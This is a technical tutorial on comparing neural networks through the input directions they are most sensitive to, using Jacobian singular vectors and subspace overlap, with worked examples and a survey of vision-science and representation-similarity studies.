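# Comparing two neural networks by the input directions they are most sensitive to: Jacobian singular vectors and subspace overlap

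## What the Jacobian says about a model's sensitivity

The Jacobian of a neural network at a given input is a table of derivatives that describes how any small change to that input affects the network's response. The singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, turns this table into a list of input directions, ranked from the one that changes the response most to those that don't change it at all. Researchers can compare two networks that take the same inputs by measuring how much the top directions in their lists overlap. Much of this work comes from vision science, where the inputs are images and the networks serve as models of the brain or of human perception.

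McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, fitted 14 pre-trained image networks to brain-scanner recordings. They gave each network a linear readout that turned its internal features into a predicted response for every voxel (a small block of brain tissue). Neuroscientists call the network and its readout together an encoding model. All 14 models predicted the responses to held-out images about equally well, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. That is why it is useful to test whether they also react to the same small changes to an image.

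Equal accuracy doesn't settle that, and functions of one variable are enough to see why. Take $f(x)=x$ and $g(x)=x+\sin(2\pi x)$. They have the same value at every whole number, so a test set of whole numbers can't tell them apart. But the slope of $f$ at those points is 1, and the slope of $g$ is $1+2\pi$, about 7.3. A test on finitely many inputs pins down the values at those inputs and leaves the slopes free. (Architecture and training constrain the slopes of a real network as well, so how far two real models differ is something to measure.)

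### From a change of the input to a change of the response

Let the input $x$ be a list of $p$ numbers, such as pixel values, and the response $r(x)$ a list of $m$ numbers, such as the predicted activity of $m$ voxels. The Jacobian $J$ is the $m$-by-$p$ matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial r_i/\partial x_j$, the rate at which response $i$ changes as $x_j$ alone increases. Row $i$ is the gradient of response $i$, and column $j$ contains the rates at which all $m$ responses change with $x_j$.

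Now add a perturbation $\delta$, a list of $p$ small changes, one per pixel. For a smooth model, Taylor's theorem gives

$$r(x+\delta)=r(x)+J\delta+\text{remainder},$$

and the remainder shrinks with the square of the perturbation's length. Dropping it leaves the first-order approximation: the response change $\Delta r$ is about $J\delta$. With a single input and $r=x^2$, for example, the slope at $x=3$ is 6. A step of 0.1 should then change the response by 0.6, and the true change is 0.61. A step of 1 should change it by 6, and the true change is 7.

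How small a perturbation must be for the first-order approximation to hold depends on the network. In their perturbation experiments, McNeal and Ratan Murty mostly used a perturbation of length 5 on images with $224\times224\times3=150{,}528$ pixel values. Spread evenly, this changes each value by a little over 3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, which pilot data put below what people notice. It may still be too large for the approximation, which they warn may break down where a model is strongly nonlinear. The results below are exact for $J\delta$ and approximate for the real change in response.

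The Jacobian also depends on the input at which it is computed. The one exception is a purely linear model, whose Jacobian is its weight matrix for every input; the tutorial for plenoptic, a Python library for testing models of perception, starts with this case. For any other model, a different image gives a different Jacobian and, in general, a different list of sensitive directions.

### Why the first right singular vector wins

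Suppose a model has three pixels and two responses, and at some image its Jacobian is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}3&2&2\\2&3&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising the first pixel by one unit changes the responses by $(3,2)$, which has length $\sqrt{13}\approx3.6$. Raising the third by one unit changes them by $(2,-2)$, which has length $\sqrt{8}\approx2.8$. A step a hundred times smaller would make each change a hundred times smaller. Changing several pixels at once, with a combined step of length 1, might change the responses more.

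The squared length of any vector is its product with itself, so

$$\|\Delta r\|^2\approx(J\delta)^\top(J\delta)=\delta^\top(J^\top J)\,\delta.$$

Written out for $\delta=(a,b,c)$ in the example, this is $13a^2+13b^2+8c^2+24ab+4ac-4bc$. Every term is a product of two components of $\delta$, and an expression of that kind is a quadratic form. The matrix $J^\top J$ stores its coefficients:

$$J^\top J=\begin{pmatrix}13&12&2\\12&13&-2\\2&-2&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

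The big cross term, $24ab$, is already a hint that moving the first two pixels together pays off.

We can find the maximum exactly using the eigenvectors of $J^\top J$, which are the vectors that the matrix only rescales. Every symmetric $p$-by-$p$ matrix has $p$ mutually perpendicular unit eigenvectors, and $J^\top J$ is symmetric. We write its eigenvectors as $v_1,\dots,v_p$, with $J^\top J v_i=\lambda_i v_i$, numbered so that $\lambda_1$ is the largest of the scaling factors, or eigenvalues. None of the eigenvalues is negative, because $\lambda_i=\|Jv_i\|^2$.

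Any perturbation of length 1 is a mixture $\delta=c_1v_1+\dots+c_pv_p$ in which the squares $c_i^2$ add up to 1. Put this into the quadratic form and the cross terms vanish, since the $v_i$ are perpendicular:

$$\|J\delta\|^2=\lambda_1c_1^2+\lambda_2c_2^2+\dots+\lambda_pc_p^2.$$

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so it is at most $\lambda_1$, and it equals $\lambda_1$ when all the weight is on $v_1$. The most effective small perturbation of a given length therefore points along $v_1$ or, equally, $-v_1$. For perturbations perpendicular to $v_1$, the weight $c_1$ is zero, so by the same argument the most effective direction is $v_2$ or $-v_2$, and so on for the remaining eigenvectors. If $\lambda_1=\lambda_2$, every direction in the plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$ is equally effective.

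The vectors $v_i$ are the right singular vectors of $J$. The square root of $\lambda_i$ is the singular value $\sigma_i$, the size of the response change for a unit step along $v_i$. Some texts run the logic the other way: the textbook chapter *Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* defines the first singular vector of a matrix $A$ as the unit vector that maximises $|Av|$. For the example the list is this:

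| Input direction | Response change for a unit step | Singular value | Left singular vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | $(3.54,\ 3.54)$ | 5 | $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ |
| $v_2=(1,-1,4)/\sqrt{18}$ | $(2.12,\ -2.12)$ | 3 | $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ |
| $v_3=(2,-2,-1)/3$ | $(0,\ 0)$ | 0 | none |

Raising the first two pixels together gives a change of 5, compared with 3.6 for either alone. The last column shows the direction of the response change, given by the left singular vector $u_i$, which is $Jv_i$ scaled to length 1. A step along $v_1$ raises both responses equally, while a step along $v_2$ raises one and lowers the other. The left singular vectors are also perpendicular to one another. The singular value decomposition writes the whole matrix as $J=\sum_i\sigma_iu_iv_i^\top$. Applying $J$ to a perturbation multiplies its component along each $v_i$ by $\sigma_i$ and turns it into a component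 along $u_i$.

(A warning for anyone who reads the original: the appendix of McNeal and Ratan Murty names $\sigma_1$ as the optimal attack. $\sigma_1$ is a number. The attack is a step along $v_1$, and $\sigma_1$ is its gain.)

"Most effective" here means changing the response as a whole the most. The first response alone changes most along its own gradient, $(3,2,2)$, where a unit step changes it by $\sqrt{17}\approx4.12$, compared with 3.54 along $v_1$. That gradient step changes the two responses jointly by 4.56, compared with 5 along $v_1$. More generally, McNeal and Ratan Murty show that for any one voxel, a step along $v_1$ achieves the best possible change multiplied by the cosine of the angle between $v_1$ and that voxel's gradient.

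A matrix with $m$ rows has at most $m$ non-zero singular values, so whenever a model has more inputs than responses, some changes to the input have no first-order effect. The example in the table has three pixels and two responses, which leaves one such direction, the one with the zero. With 50 voxels and 150,528 pixel values, there are at least 150,478 such directions. A random perturbation spreads its length over all 150,528 directions, so by the averaging formula its typical (root-mean-square) effect is at most $\sqrt{50/150{,}528}$, or under 2%, of the effect of the best perturbation of the same size. This helps explain why random noise barely changes these models' responses while targeted noise of the same size changes them a lot.

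### The perturbation subspace

Consider a second model with the same three pixels and two responses, and flip the sign of the middle column:

$$J_B=\begin{pmatrix}3&-2&2\\2&-3&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second model's singular values are again 5, 3 and 0, so it matches the first model on any measure of how sensitive it is. But its leading direction is $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$, which is perpendicular to the first model's. A unit step in this direction changes the second model's response by 5 and the first model's by 1. Comparing only singular values misses this difference in direction.

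Comparing only the leading directions is also incomplete, because a model may have many other directions that matter nearly as much. McNeal and Ratan Murty therefore compare what they call the perturbation subspace, the set of all linear combinations of the first $k$ right singular vectors of $J$. For each person and brain region, they used the 50 best voxels, judged by signal quality and prediction accuracy, and set $k$ equal to the number of voxels. Their subspace therefore has 50 dimensions, within an image space of 150,528. If the Jacobian has full rank, this subspace contains every right singular vector with a nonzero singular value.

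Three scores, each ranging from 0 to 1, measure how closely two models' perturbation subspaces align. The leading cosine is the absolute cosine between the models' first right singular vectors. Projection energy measures how much of one model's leading direction lies inside the other model's subspace. The mean principal cosine compares the entire subspaces by repeatedly pairing their closest remaining directions and averaging the cosines between the paired directions.

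A subspace describes which input directions a model is sensitive to, but not how strongly the model responds along each one. Two models could have the same subspace even if one responds ten times as strongly as the other, or if they rank the shared directions in opposite orders. This omission is deliberate. *Compact but Moving* (2026), a study of recurrent world models, compares right singular subspaces by their principal angles and likewise leaves out the singular values and the output directions.

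### Where the idea comes from

*Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) introduced the same eigenvectors to vision science as "eigen-distortions". It starts from Fisher information, which measures how well an ideal observer could detect a small change from noisy responses. If the noise is Gaussian, independent and equally strong in every response, the Fisher information matrix is proportional to $J^\top J$. The paper uses $J$ for the Fisher matrix rather than the Jacobian, which can confuse readers who know the later papers. For one model at a time, Berardino and colleagues computed the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues, added each to a photograph, and measured how strong it had to be before people could see it. If a model resembles human vision, people should easily see the distortion with the largest eigenvalue and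 hardly notice the one with the smallest.

Their results are an early example of how similar accuracy can hide differences between models. Three of their models predicted human ratings of image quality about equally well, with correlations of 0.86, 0.84 and 0.82. The model with the lowest correlation did best when the three were compared by their eigen-distortions. It was a hand-built model of early visual processing with 12 parameters, and it beat a convolutional network with 436,908 parameters.

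Methods for comparing several models came a few years later. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues compared two models by finding the directions in which the ratio of the models' sensitivities is most extreme. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2024) describes this method and extends it to any number of models by finding a pair of distortions that separates the models as much as possible. Both methods search for directions on which models disagree. Subspace overlap instead measures whether the directions each model is most sensitive to coincide. McNeal and Ratan Murty came to it from work on adversarial attacks, which are perturbations optimised to change a model's output. Their earlier paper with a third colleague, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* (2024), showed that these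 attacks reveal differences that accuracy misses.

### How this differs from comparing activations

Researchers usually compare two networks by running both on the same inputs and comparing the activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) surveys dozens of measures of this kind, which all start from a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. The table records the activations for each input but not how they would change if the input changed slightly, which is what the Jacobian describes.

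Right singular vectors are also easier to compare across models than activations are. Neuron 12 of one network has no predetermined counterpart in another, so anyone comparing activations has to choose which rearrangements to ignore, for instance whether two sets of activations count as equal when a rotation carries one onto the other. Right singular vectors are lists of pixel changes, and the two models share the pixels. Rotating a model's responses by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ doesn't change its right singular vectors, because $(QJ)^\top(QJ)=J^\top J$. This advantage disappears when the derivatives are taken with respect to a hidden layer, because each model's hidden layer has its own coordinates. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, use Jacobians from a hidden layer to the output, so they have to fit a rotation between two models before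 they can carry a direction from one to the other.

*Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds* (Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, 2026) compares networks on the input side using more of $J^\top J$ than a subspace. It uses this matrix to measure distances along the surface that the data form inside a network. In the paper's example, a flat sheet and the same sheet rolled up have identical distances along their surfaces, but they are very different by standard activation measures.

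Activations are still useful for comparing models. Adding a constant to a model's response leaves its Jacobian unchanged, so two models can have equal Jacobians at an image and still respond to it differently. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) tested how well different scores match up corresponding layers of independently trained networks. The best sensitivity-based score, an average of $J^\top J$ over many images, was right 93.8% of the time, compared with 94.4% for linear centred kernel alignment, a standard activation measure.

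## Setting up two Jacobians that can be compared

The two three-pixel models were easy to compare because they took the same pixels in the same units and returned the same number of responses. Real networks have their own preprocessing, layers and scales, so comparing their Jacobians requires choosing what counts as the input, what counts as the response, and how to measure the size of a change in each. Changing these choices can turn a low overlap into a high one, even if the networks are the same.

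### Putting both models on the same pixels

Photographs are usually preprocessed before they reach an image network. A typical pipeline resizes and crops the photograph, then subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. Inception v3 and ResNet-50 are both among the 14 networks in the study by McNeal and Ratan Murty, but Inception v3 normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels and ResNet-50 takes 224 by 224. If we differentiate each network with respect to the array that reaches its first layer, the Jacobians have 268,203 and 150,528 columns respectively. Their right singular vectors then have different numbers of entries, so the cosine between them is undefined.

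The remedy is to treat the preprocessing as part of the model. Write $N$ for the preprocessing and $g$ for the network, so that the complete model is $f(x)=g(N(x))$. By the chain rule,

$$J_f(x)=J_g(N(x))\,D_N,$$

where $D_N$ is the matrix of derivatives of the preprocessing. Interpolation, cropping and normalisation are all linear apart from an added constant, so for images of a given size $D_N$ is one fixed matrix. In practice nobody writes it out. It is enough to code the preprocessing in differentiable operations and to differentiate the whole chain. The Python library glass_box_umap does the multiplication explicitly for a different kind of preprocessing, principal component analysis, which replaces many features with a few weighted sums of them. One of its functions takes a Jacobian with respect to the sums and multiplies it on the right by the matrix of weights, which gives the Jacobian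 with respect to the original features.

Forgetting the normalisation often does little harm. The usual constants for ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, divide the red, green and blue channels by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. That is nearly the same number three times, so it multiplies the Jacobian by about 4.4 and hardly turns its singular vectors. Resizing and cropping matter more. If a model first averages each 2-by-2 block of pixels, all its sensitive directions are constant within each block, and if it crops the image, the pixels outside the crop have a derivative of zero. Those are real properties of the model as a function of the photograph, and the comparison ought to include them. (Rounding to whole pixel values is the exception. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so one has to leave it out.)

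The network should also be in evaluation mode, which glass_box_umap sets before it differentiates. In training mode, the Jacobian would change from run to run, because dropout switches off random units and batch normalisation makes the response to one image depend on the other images in the batch.

Two models can also be compared on a shared input other than pixels. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani let $x=\psi(s)$, where $s$ is a short list of stimulus coordinates and $\psi$ draws the corresponding image. By the same chain rule, the Jacobian with respect to $s$ is $J_f(\psi(s))\,D\psi(s)$. For recordings from mouse visual cortex, they used the orientation, spatial frequency and phase of a striped pattern as coordinates. Two models could respond identically to changes in these coordinates but differently to changes in almost every pixel-level direction, so Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani warn that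 a change of $\psi$ "changes the scientific question".

### Choosing the response and its scale

The response $r$ may be a classifier's class scores, the activations of a hidden layer or a set of predicted voxels. Replacing $r$ with $Ar$, for some matrix $A$, replaces $J$ with $AJ$ and $J^\top J$ with $J^\top A^\top AJ$. Rotating the responses leaves $J^\top J$ unchanged, and rescaling them all equally changes only the singular values. Rescaling some responses more than others can also change the right singular vectors.

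The first three-pixel model has gradients $(3,2,2)$ and $(2,3,-2)$ and leading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. If we record the first response in units half as large, its values double. The gradients become $(6,4,4)$ and $(2,3,-2)$, and the leading direction moves to about $(0.74,0.55,0.39)$. The cosine between the old and new leading directions is 0.91, even though both come from the same model. If we keep scaling up the first response, the leading direction approaches the direction of that response's gradient and the cosine falls to 0.86.

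The two gradients still span the same plane, though. The rows of $AJ$ are linear combinations of the rows of $J$, and if $A$ is invertible, the reverse also holds. So when the perturbation subspace contains every direction with a non-zero singular value, no invertible rescaling of the responses can change it. This applies to the 50-dimensional subspaces of McNeal and Ratan Murty, as long as the 50 voxel gradients are linearly independent. Their leading cosine and projection energy do depend on voxel scaling, because both involve the leading direction. They report that normalising the voxel responses did not significantly affect their results, but they say this about attack strength and give no separate figures for the subspace scores.

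Predicted voxels are easier to compare than hidden units because both models predict the same 50 measured quantities on the same scale, so any rescaling applies equally to both. The scale of a hidden unit is much more arbitrary. Many networks pass activations through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In such a network, multiplying one unit's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every image, but multiplies one row of the hidden layer's Jacobian by 10. Two networks that compute the same output can therefore have different leading directions at the same hidden layer. Using the full span of the gradients instead doesn't help if the layer is wide, because the gradients may span the whole image space when the layer has more units than the image has pixels. It is sensible to divide each unit's activation by its standard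 deviation over a set of images, which cancels this kind of rescaling.

With a classifier, one has to choose between the raw class scores and the probabilities. If $z$ is the list of raw scores and $q$ the list of probabilities that the softmax function computes from them, then

$$J_q=(\operatorname{diag}(q)-qq^\top)\,J_z.$$

When the top class has a probability of 0.999, no entry of the matrix in brackets is larger than about 0.001. The Jacobian of the probabilities is then tiny, and its leading direction mostly concerns the two most probable classes. The Jacobian of the raw scores avoids this problem, but it also includes changes that add the same amount to every score, which have no effect on the probabilities. Subtracting the average score from every score before computing the Jacobian removes these changes.

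### Weighting the response by its noise

Up to this point a change of one unit counts the same in whichever response it occurs. If the responses are noisy, a change should count for less where the noise could easily have produced it. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a covariance matrix $S$ that doesn't depend on the image. Feather and colleagues then replace $J^\top J$ with the Fisher information matrix

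$$I=J^\top S^{-1}J.$$

For a small perturbation $\delta$, $\delta^\top I\delta$ is the squared change in the mean response, measured in units of the noise. Using $I$ is equivalent to rescaling the responses with $A=S^{-1/2}$ and then proceeding as before. If the noise is independent across responses and has the same variance in each, the singular vectors don't change.

Correlated noise can make a large difference. In the three-pixel model, $v_1$ moves both responses together and $v_2$ moves them apart, with singular values of 5 and 3. Give each response a noise variance of 1 and let the two noises have a correlation of 0.8. The noise now often moves both responses together, which hides the effect of $v_1$, and seldom moves them apart. In units of noise, the effect of $v_1$ is $5/\sqrt{1.8}\approx3.7$ and that of $v_2$ is $3/\sqrt{0.2}\approx6.7$. The leading direction has switched to one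 perpendicular to the old one. (The switch happens once the correlation exceeds 0.47.)

A deterministic network has no noise, so we have to assume its $S$. Feather and colleagues used equal, independent Gaussian noise and acknowledge that this doesn't generally represent neural responses. They suggest Poisson variability, in which the variance equals the mean. If we ignore the dependence between responses, this divides each squared response change by the mean response. For predicted voxels, an experimenter could estimate $S$ from repeated viewings. McNeal and Ratan Murty worked with plain $J^\top J$, but the brain-scanner data they used include three viewings of each image by each person.

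### Choosing the unit of distance

The leading direction is the step of length 1 that changes the output most, to first order, so it depends on how we measure length. Suppose we switch to new input coordinates $x'=Mx$, where $M$ is an invertible matrix. Since $x=M^{-1}x'$, the Jacobian with respect to the new coordinates is $JM^{-1}$. The overlap between two models stays the same if $M$ is a rotation, but other choices of $M$ can change it a great deal.

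Take two models with two inputs and one response each, and let their gradients be $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. With only one response, the leading direction is the direction of the gradient. The two gradients are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Now measure the second input in units three times as large, so that $x_2'=x_2/3$. A unit step in $x_2'$ is three of the old units, which multiplies the derivative by 3. The gradients become $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$, and the cosine becomes

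$$\frac{1\cdot1-3\cdot3}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}}=-0.8.$$

The absolute cosine has gone from 0 to 0.8, although neither model has changed. With a factor of 10 instead of 3, it would be 0.98.

Some facts about the two Jacobians do not depend on the choice of input coordinates. If every row of $J_B$ is a combination of the rows of $J_A$, the same is true after we multiply both on the right by $M^{-1}$. So if the full spans of two models' gradients coincide, they coincide in every coordinate system, and the number of dimensions they share is also fixed. The perturbations that produce no first-order response in a model are also the same physical changes in any units. But any overlap below 1 can change with the coordinates, including an overlap of 0, as the example shows.

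Images can be measured in different units, and the choice can change the directions a model is most sensitive to. Switching from stored pixel values to the light that a screen emits changes them, whereas switching from a brightness scale of 0 to 1 to one of 0 to 255 has no effect because it rescales all the pixels equally. If the light grows as the pixel value $v$ to the power 2.4, the exponent that Berardino and colleagues specify for viewing their images, the derivative with respect to light is the derivative with respect to $v$ divided by $2.4\,v^{1.4}$. The conversion factor is about 22 times larger at a dark pixel ($v=0.1$) than at a bright one ($v=0.9$), so directions in light units put much more weight on the shadows. Light is a reasonable choice for studying human vision, and pixel values for studying attacks on image files, but both models need the same unit and readers need to know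 which was used.

Length can also be measured in other ways. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) defines a $(p,q)$-singular vector as the step $v$ that maximises $\|Jv\|_q$ subject to $\|v\|_p=1$. Here $p$ and $q$ specify how length is measured, not the number of pixels. Ordinary singular vectors have $p=q=2$. Setting $p=\infty$ limits the largest change to any one pixel, which is a common constraint on adversarial attacks. For a single response with gradient $(3,2,2)$, the best step under that limit is $(1,1,1)$, because the response increases most when every pixel moves by the full amount. In an image with very many pixels and a gradient whose entries follow a bell curve around zero, the cosine between the best steps for $p=2$ and $p=\infty$ is about 0.80.

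McNeal and Ratan Murty repeated their attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel, and the resulting voxel sensitivities had a correlation of 0.97 with those from the Euclidean attacks. This is good evidence that the choice of length hardly affects which models and voxels are sensitive, but it doesn't show whether the choice affects the directions they are sensitive to. Keeping the Euclidean length is practical for comparing subspaces because it yields a ranked list of perpendicular directions, which are needed to compute principal angles.

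### Computing the singular vectors when the response is small

Deep-learning libraries compute derivatives by automatic differentiation. One backward pass takes a list of weights $u$, one per response, and returns $J^\top u$, the gradient of the weighted sum of the responses. A weight of 1 on response $i$ and 0 on the others gives row $i$ of $J$. A model with $m$ responses therefore needs $m$ backward passes, so the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of responses, as *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) points out. PyTorch's `jacrev` function carries out this procedure, and glass_box_umap combines it with a second function, `vmap`, that handles many inputs at once.

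For 50 voxels and 150,528 pixel values, $J$ has about 7.5 million entries. At four bytes each, that is 30 MB per image. (The default batch of 1,024 inputs in glass_box_umap would need 31 GB at this size, so one has to reduce it.) The matrix $J^\top J$, whose eigenvectors we want, has 150,528 rows and as many columns and would take about 90 GB. Fortunately there is no need to build it. The matrix $JJ^\top$ is only 50 by 50, and its eigenvectors are the left singular vectors:

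$$JJ^\top u_i=\sigma_i^2u_i.$$

Multiply both sides on the left by $J^\top$ and the equation becomes $J^\top J(J^\top u_i)=\sigma_i^2(J^\top u_i)$. So $J^\top u_i$ is an eigenvector of the huge matrix, with the same eigenvalue. Its length is $\sigma_i$, and the right singular vector is

$$v_i=\frac{J^\top u_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

For the three-pixel model, $JJ^\top$ has diagonal entries of 17 and off-diagonal entries of 8. Its eigenvectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, with eigenvalues 25 and 9. Applying $J^\top$ to the first eigenvector gives $(5,5,0)/\sqrt2$, and dividing by the singular value $\sqrt{25}=5$ gives the familiar $v_1=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$.

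This shortcut loses precision because it squares the singular values. In 32-bit arithmetic, singular values smaller than about one three-thousandth of the largest are lost to rounding error, and the corresponding $v_i$ are noise. Using 64-bit arithmetic avoids most of the problem, as does an ordinary singular value decomposition of $J$ itself, which still takes little compute with 50 rows.

The same idea works for two models at once. The overlap scores depend only on the table of inner products between the right singular vectors of model A and those of model B. Putting the singular vectors in the columns of $V_A$, $V_B$, $U_A$ and $U_B$ and the singular values on the diagonals of $\Sigma_A$ and $\Sigma_B$, we get

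$$V_A^\top V_B=\Sigma_A^{-1}U_A^\top\,(J_AJ_B^\top)\,U_B\Sigma_B^{-1}.$$

The matrices on the right-hand side are only as large as the response. *Past, Future, All at Once* (2026) uses this formula to measure how far a network's Jacobian has turned between the current and trial versions of the network. It obtains the matrices without storing either Jacobian.

Whatever code computes the Jacobian, the result is worth checking against the model itself. For a random direction $v$ and a small step $h$, $(r(x+hv)-r(x-hv))/2h$ should agree with $Jv$. Murphy and Brostow ran a test of this kind on seven families of video networks in 64-bit arithmetic, and the two calculations agreed to within 0.0041%. The built-in check in glass_box_umap instead compares $f(x)$ with $J(x)x$. This works for networks whose output doubles when the input doubles, but an ordinary network with bias terms will fail the check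 even if its Jacobian is correct.

### Computing them when the response is large

Computing the Jacobian row by row is impractical for hidden layers. The first pooling layer of VGG-19, a standard image network, has 802,816 activations, each with its own row. Khrulkov and Oseledets wanted one perturbation that would work on many images, so they stacked the Jacobians of 64 images. Storing the stacked matrix would have taken roughly 30 TB.

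But we can find the leading directions of $J$ without computing its entries, as long as we can multiply vectors by $J$ and $J^\top$. The Jacobian-vector product $Jv$ is the change in response to a perturbation $v$, and a backward pass computes the vector-Jacobian product $J^\top u$. Each product takes about as much compute as running the network a few times. Some libraries compute $Jv$ directly, but Khrulkov and Oseledets show how to get it from backward passes alone. The number $(J^\top u)^\top v$ is a linear function of $u$, and its gradient with respect to $u$ is $Jv$.

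Power iteration uses these products to find the top singular vector, $v_1$. Berardino and colleagues start with an image of white noise, multiply it by $J^\top J$ (one product of each type), rescale the result to length 1 and repeat. If the noise is the mixture $c_1v_1+c_2v_2+\dots$, then $t$ rounds multiply the coefficient of $v_i$ by $\sigma_i^{2t}$, before rescaling. Each round therefore multiplies the weight of $v_2$ relative to $v_1$ by $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^2$. With singular values of 5 and 3, five rounds reduce this relative weight to 0.6% of its starting value. With singular values of 1 and 0.95, it takes 45 rounds to reduce it to 1%. Khrulkov and Oseledets adapted the method to their other kinds of length and found that about 60 rounds were enough.

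To find $k$ directions, one can iterate on $k$ vectors together, making them perpendicular again after each round. Randomised methods are faster. They apply $J$ to slightly more than $k$ random perturbations, which gives response changes that lie mostly along the strongest left singular vectors. They then find perpendicular unit vectors that span these changes and run one backward pass for each. Each pass gives one row of a small matrix, whose right singular vectors approximate $v_1,\dots,v_k$.

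The approximation is good when the singular values fall off quickly after the first $k$. If the Jacobian has a low rank $r$, it is enough to use a number of random vectors proportional to $r$, according to *Derivative-Informed Neural Operator* (2022), a paper on learning the derivatives of physical simulations. Trained image networks may often have few singular values clearly above zero. In an example from *Neural Expansion* (2026), a network with 3,072 inputs for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, had only 10 to 15. That is close to the number of classes, so a network with a thousand classes or a response taken from an early layer could well have many more.

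*Linearized subspace refinement framework to expose hidden accuracy in trained neural networks* (2026) timed three ways of computing the top 400 directions. An exact decomposition took about 16.37 seconds, block iteration 1.22 seconds and the randomised method 0.18 seconds. All three led to nearly the same accuracy when used to improve a trained network's solution. The Jacobian contained derivatives with respect to the network's parameters, so the timings apply only roughly to input directions. The accuracy result also applies only to the subspace as a whole. When two singular values are nearly equal, an approximate method can return a good subspace but the wrong individual directions, which would make a leading cosine computed from them wrong too.

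### When the models have no input in common

Some pairs of models have no shared input. A language model reads text, for example, while an image classifier reads pixels. Their hidden layers have no shared coordinates either, and even two language models can have hidden layers of different widths. Fitting a rotation between hidden layers wouldn't make the overlap score informative, because some rotation maps any $k$-dimensional subspace exactly onto any other, so the score would be 1 for every pair of models.

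Murphy and Brostow avoid this problem by using labelled outputs. A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a score, and the score for "dog" has a counterpart in other language models. They average the Jacobian from a hidden layer to the final layer over many passages of text, then use it to compute the gradient of each word's score with respect to the hidden layer. This gives one vector per word, which is the direction in which a small change to the hidden layer most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. These vectors are rows of a Jacobian, not singular vectors.

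For each model, they then subtracted the average word vector from every word vector and tabulated the cosine between every pair. Apart from the centring and the scaling to unit length, this table is $JJ^\top$, which stays the same when the hidden layer's coordinates rotate. They compared tables using debiased centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 for proportional tables and averages 0 for unrelated ones. They used 1,456 words and 23 language models from five families, which gave 207 pairs of models from different families. The average score for these pairs rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers.

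Some of this agreement has little to do with the layers in between. The word vectors at the very end of a language model are already similar across families, and each layer passes on a copy of its input along with whatever it adds. The controls measure how much this contributes:

| Late-layer word vectors | Average CKA between families |
|---|---|
| Trained models | 0.78 |
| Trained models, after removing word co-occurrence statistics | 0.72 |
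| Final-layer word vectors alone, with no Jacobian | 0.64 |
| Random intermediate layers, trained final layer (ten models) | 0.57 |
| Trained models, with word labels shuffled | 0.002 |

So the proper baseline is around 0.6, and the trained layers add 0.14 to 0.21 to it.

The unit of distance is a problem here too. If we stretch a hidden layer by a matrix $M$ and undo the stretch in the weights that take it as input, the model's output stays the same but the angles between the word vectors change. Murphy and Brostow prove that, because the normalisation step in modern language models rescales each hidden state to a fixed length, only rotations and uniform rescalings leave the output unchanged. They also built a version of the table that weights each direction by how much the hidden state varies along it on real text. No change of coordinates affects this version, so the agreement it shows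 is evidently not an accident of the coordinates. It gave a score of 0.91, compared with 0.58 without the Jacobian and 0.54 with random layers.

Similar tables suggest that one rotation might carry each word's vector in one model to the same word's vector in another. To test this, they took 56 ordered pairs from 17 models, fitted a rotation for each pair on 6,000 words, and applied it to 300 others. They added each rotated vector to the receiving model's hidden states and recorded how the scores of 2,499 other words changed. They compared these changes with those caused by the receiving model's own vector for the same word. The rank correlation was 0.78 in middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, and a rotation fitted on shuffled words did no better than chance. Testing on held-out words is essential because a rotation between spaces with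 thousands of dimensions can fit a lot of noise.

A rotation fitted on ordinary activations did about as well between language models, with a correlation of 0.81, so there the Jacobian adds a second kind of evidence for similarity but not a better map. The Jacobian did give a better map when the receiver was the image-reading part of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. After fitting on the same 512 words, rotated Jacobian vectors made the model name a new object in 80% of tests, compared with 41% for rotated activations. But the activations in that test came from cluttered photographs. When Murphy and Brostow refitted every map on 155 concrete classes and took the activations from clean crops of single objects, the gap narrowed to 58% for Jacobian vectors and 47% for activations.

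The method also links language models to 19 image classifiers trained without any text. A rotated word vector raised the matching class's score, relative to the other classes, by 3.10 natural-log units, compared with 0.06 for a shuffled rotation. The classifier's own vector raised it by 13.5, so the rotated vector had 23% of that effect. Closely related classes shared about two-thirds of the rotated vector's effect.

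The alignment failed for two kinds of vision network. The first was a group of 14 networks from the DINOv2 and DINOv3 families, which learn from images without labels. Murphy and Brostow trained a linear classifier on top of each frozen network. They measured how many of a word's ten nearest neighbours a network shared with the language models, on a scale where chance is 0. The networks' activations scored 0.215, but their Jacobian vectors scored only 0.140. That was lower than the 0.174 scored by the same networks with randomised layers and a refitted classifier. Larger networks also did worse than smaller ones.

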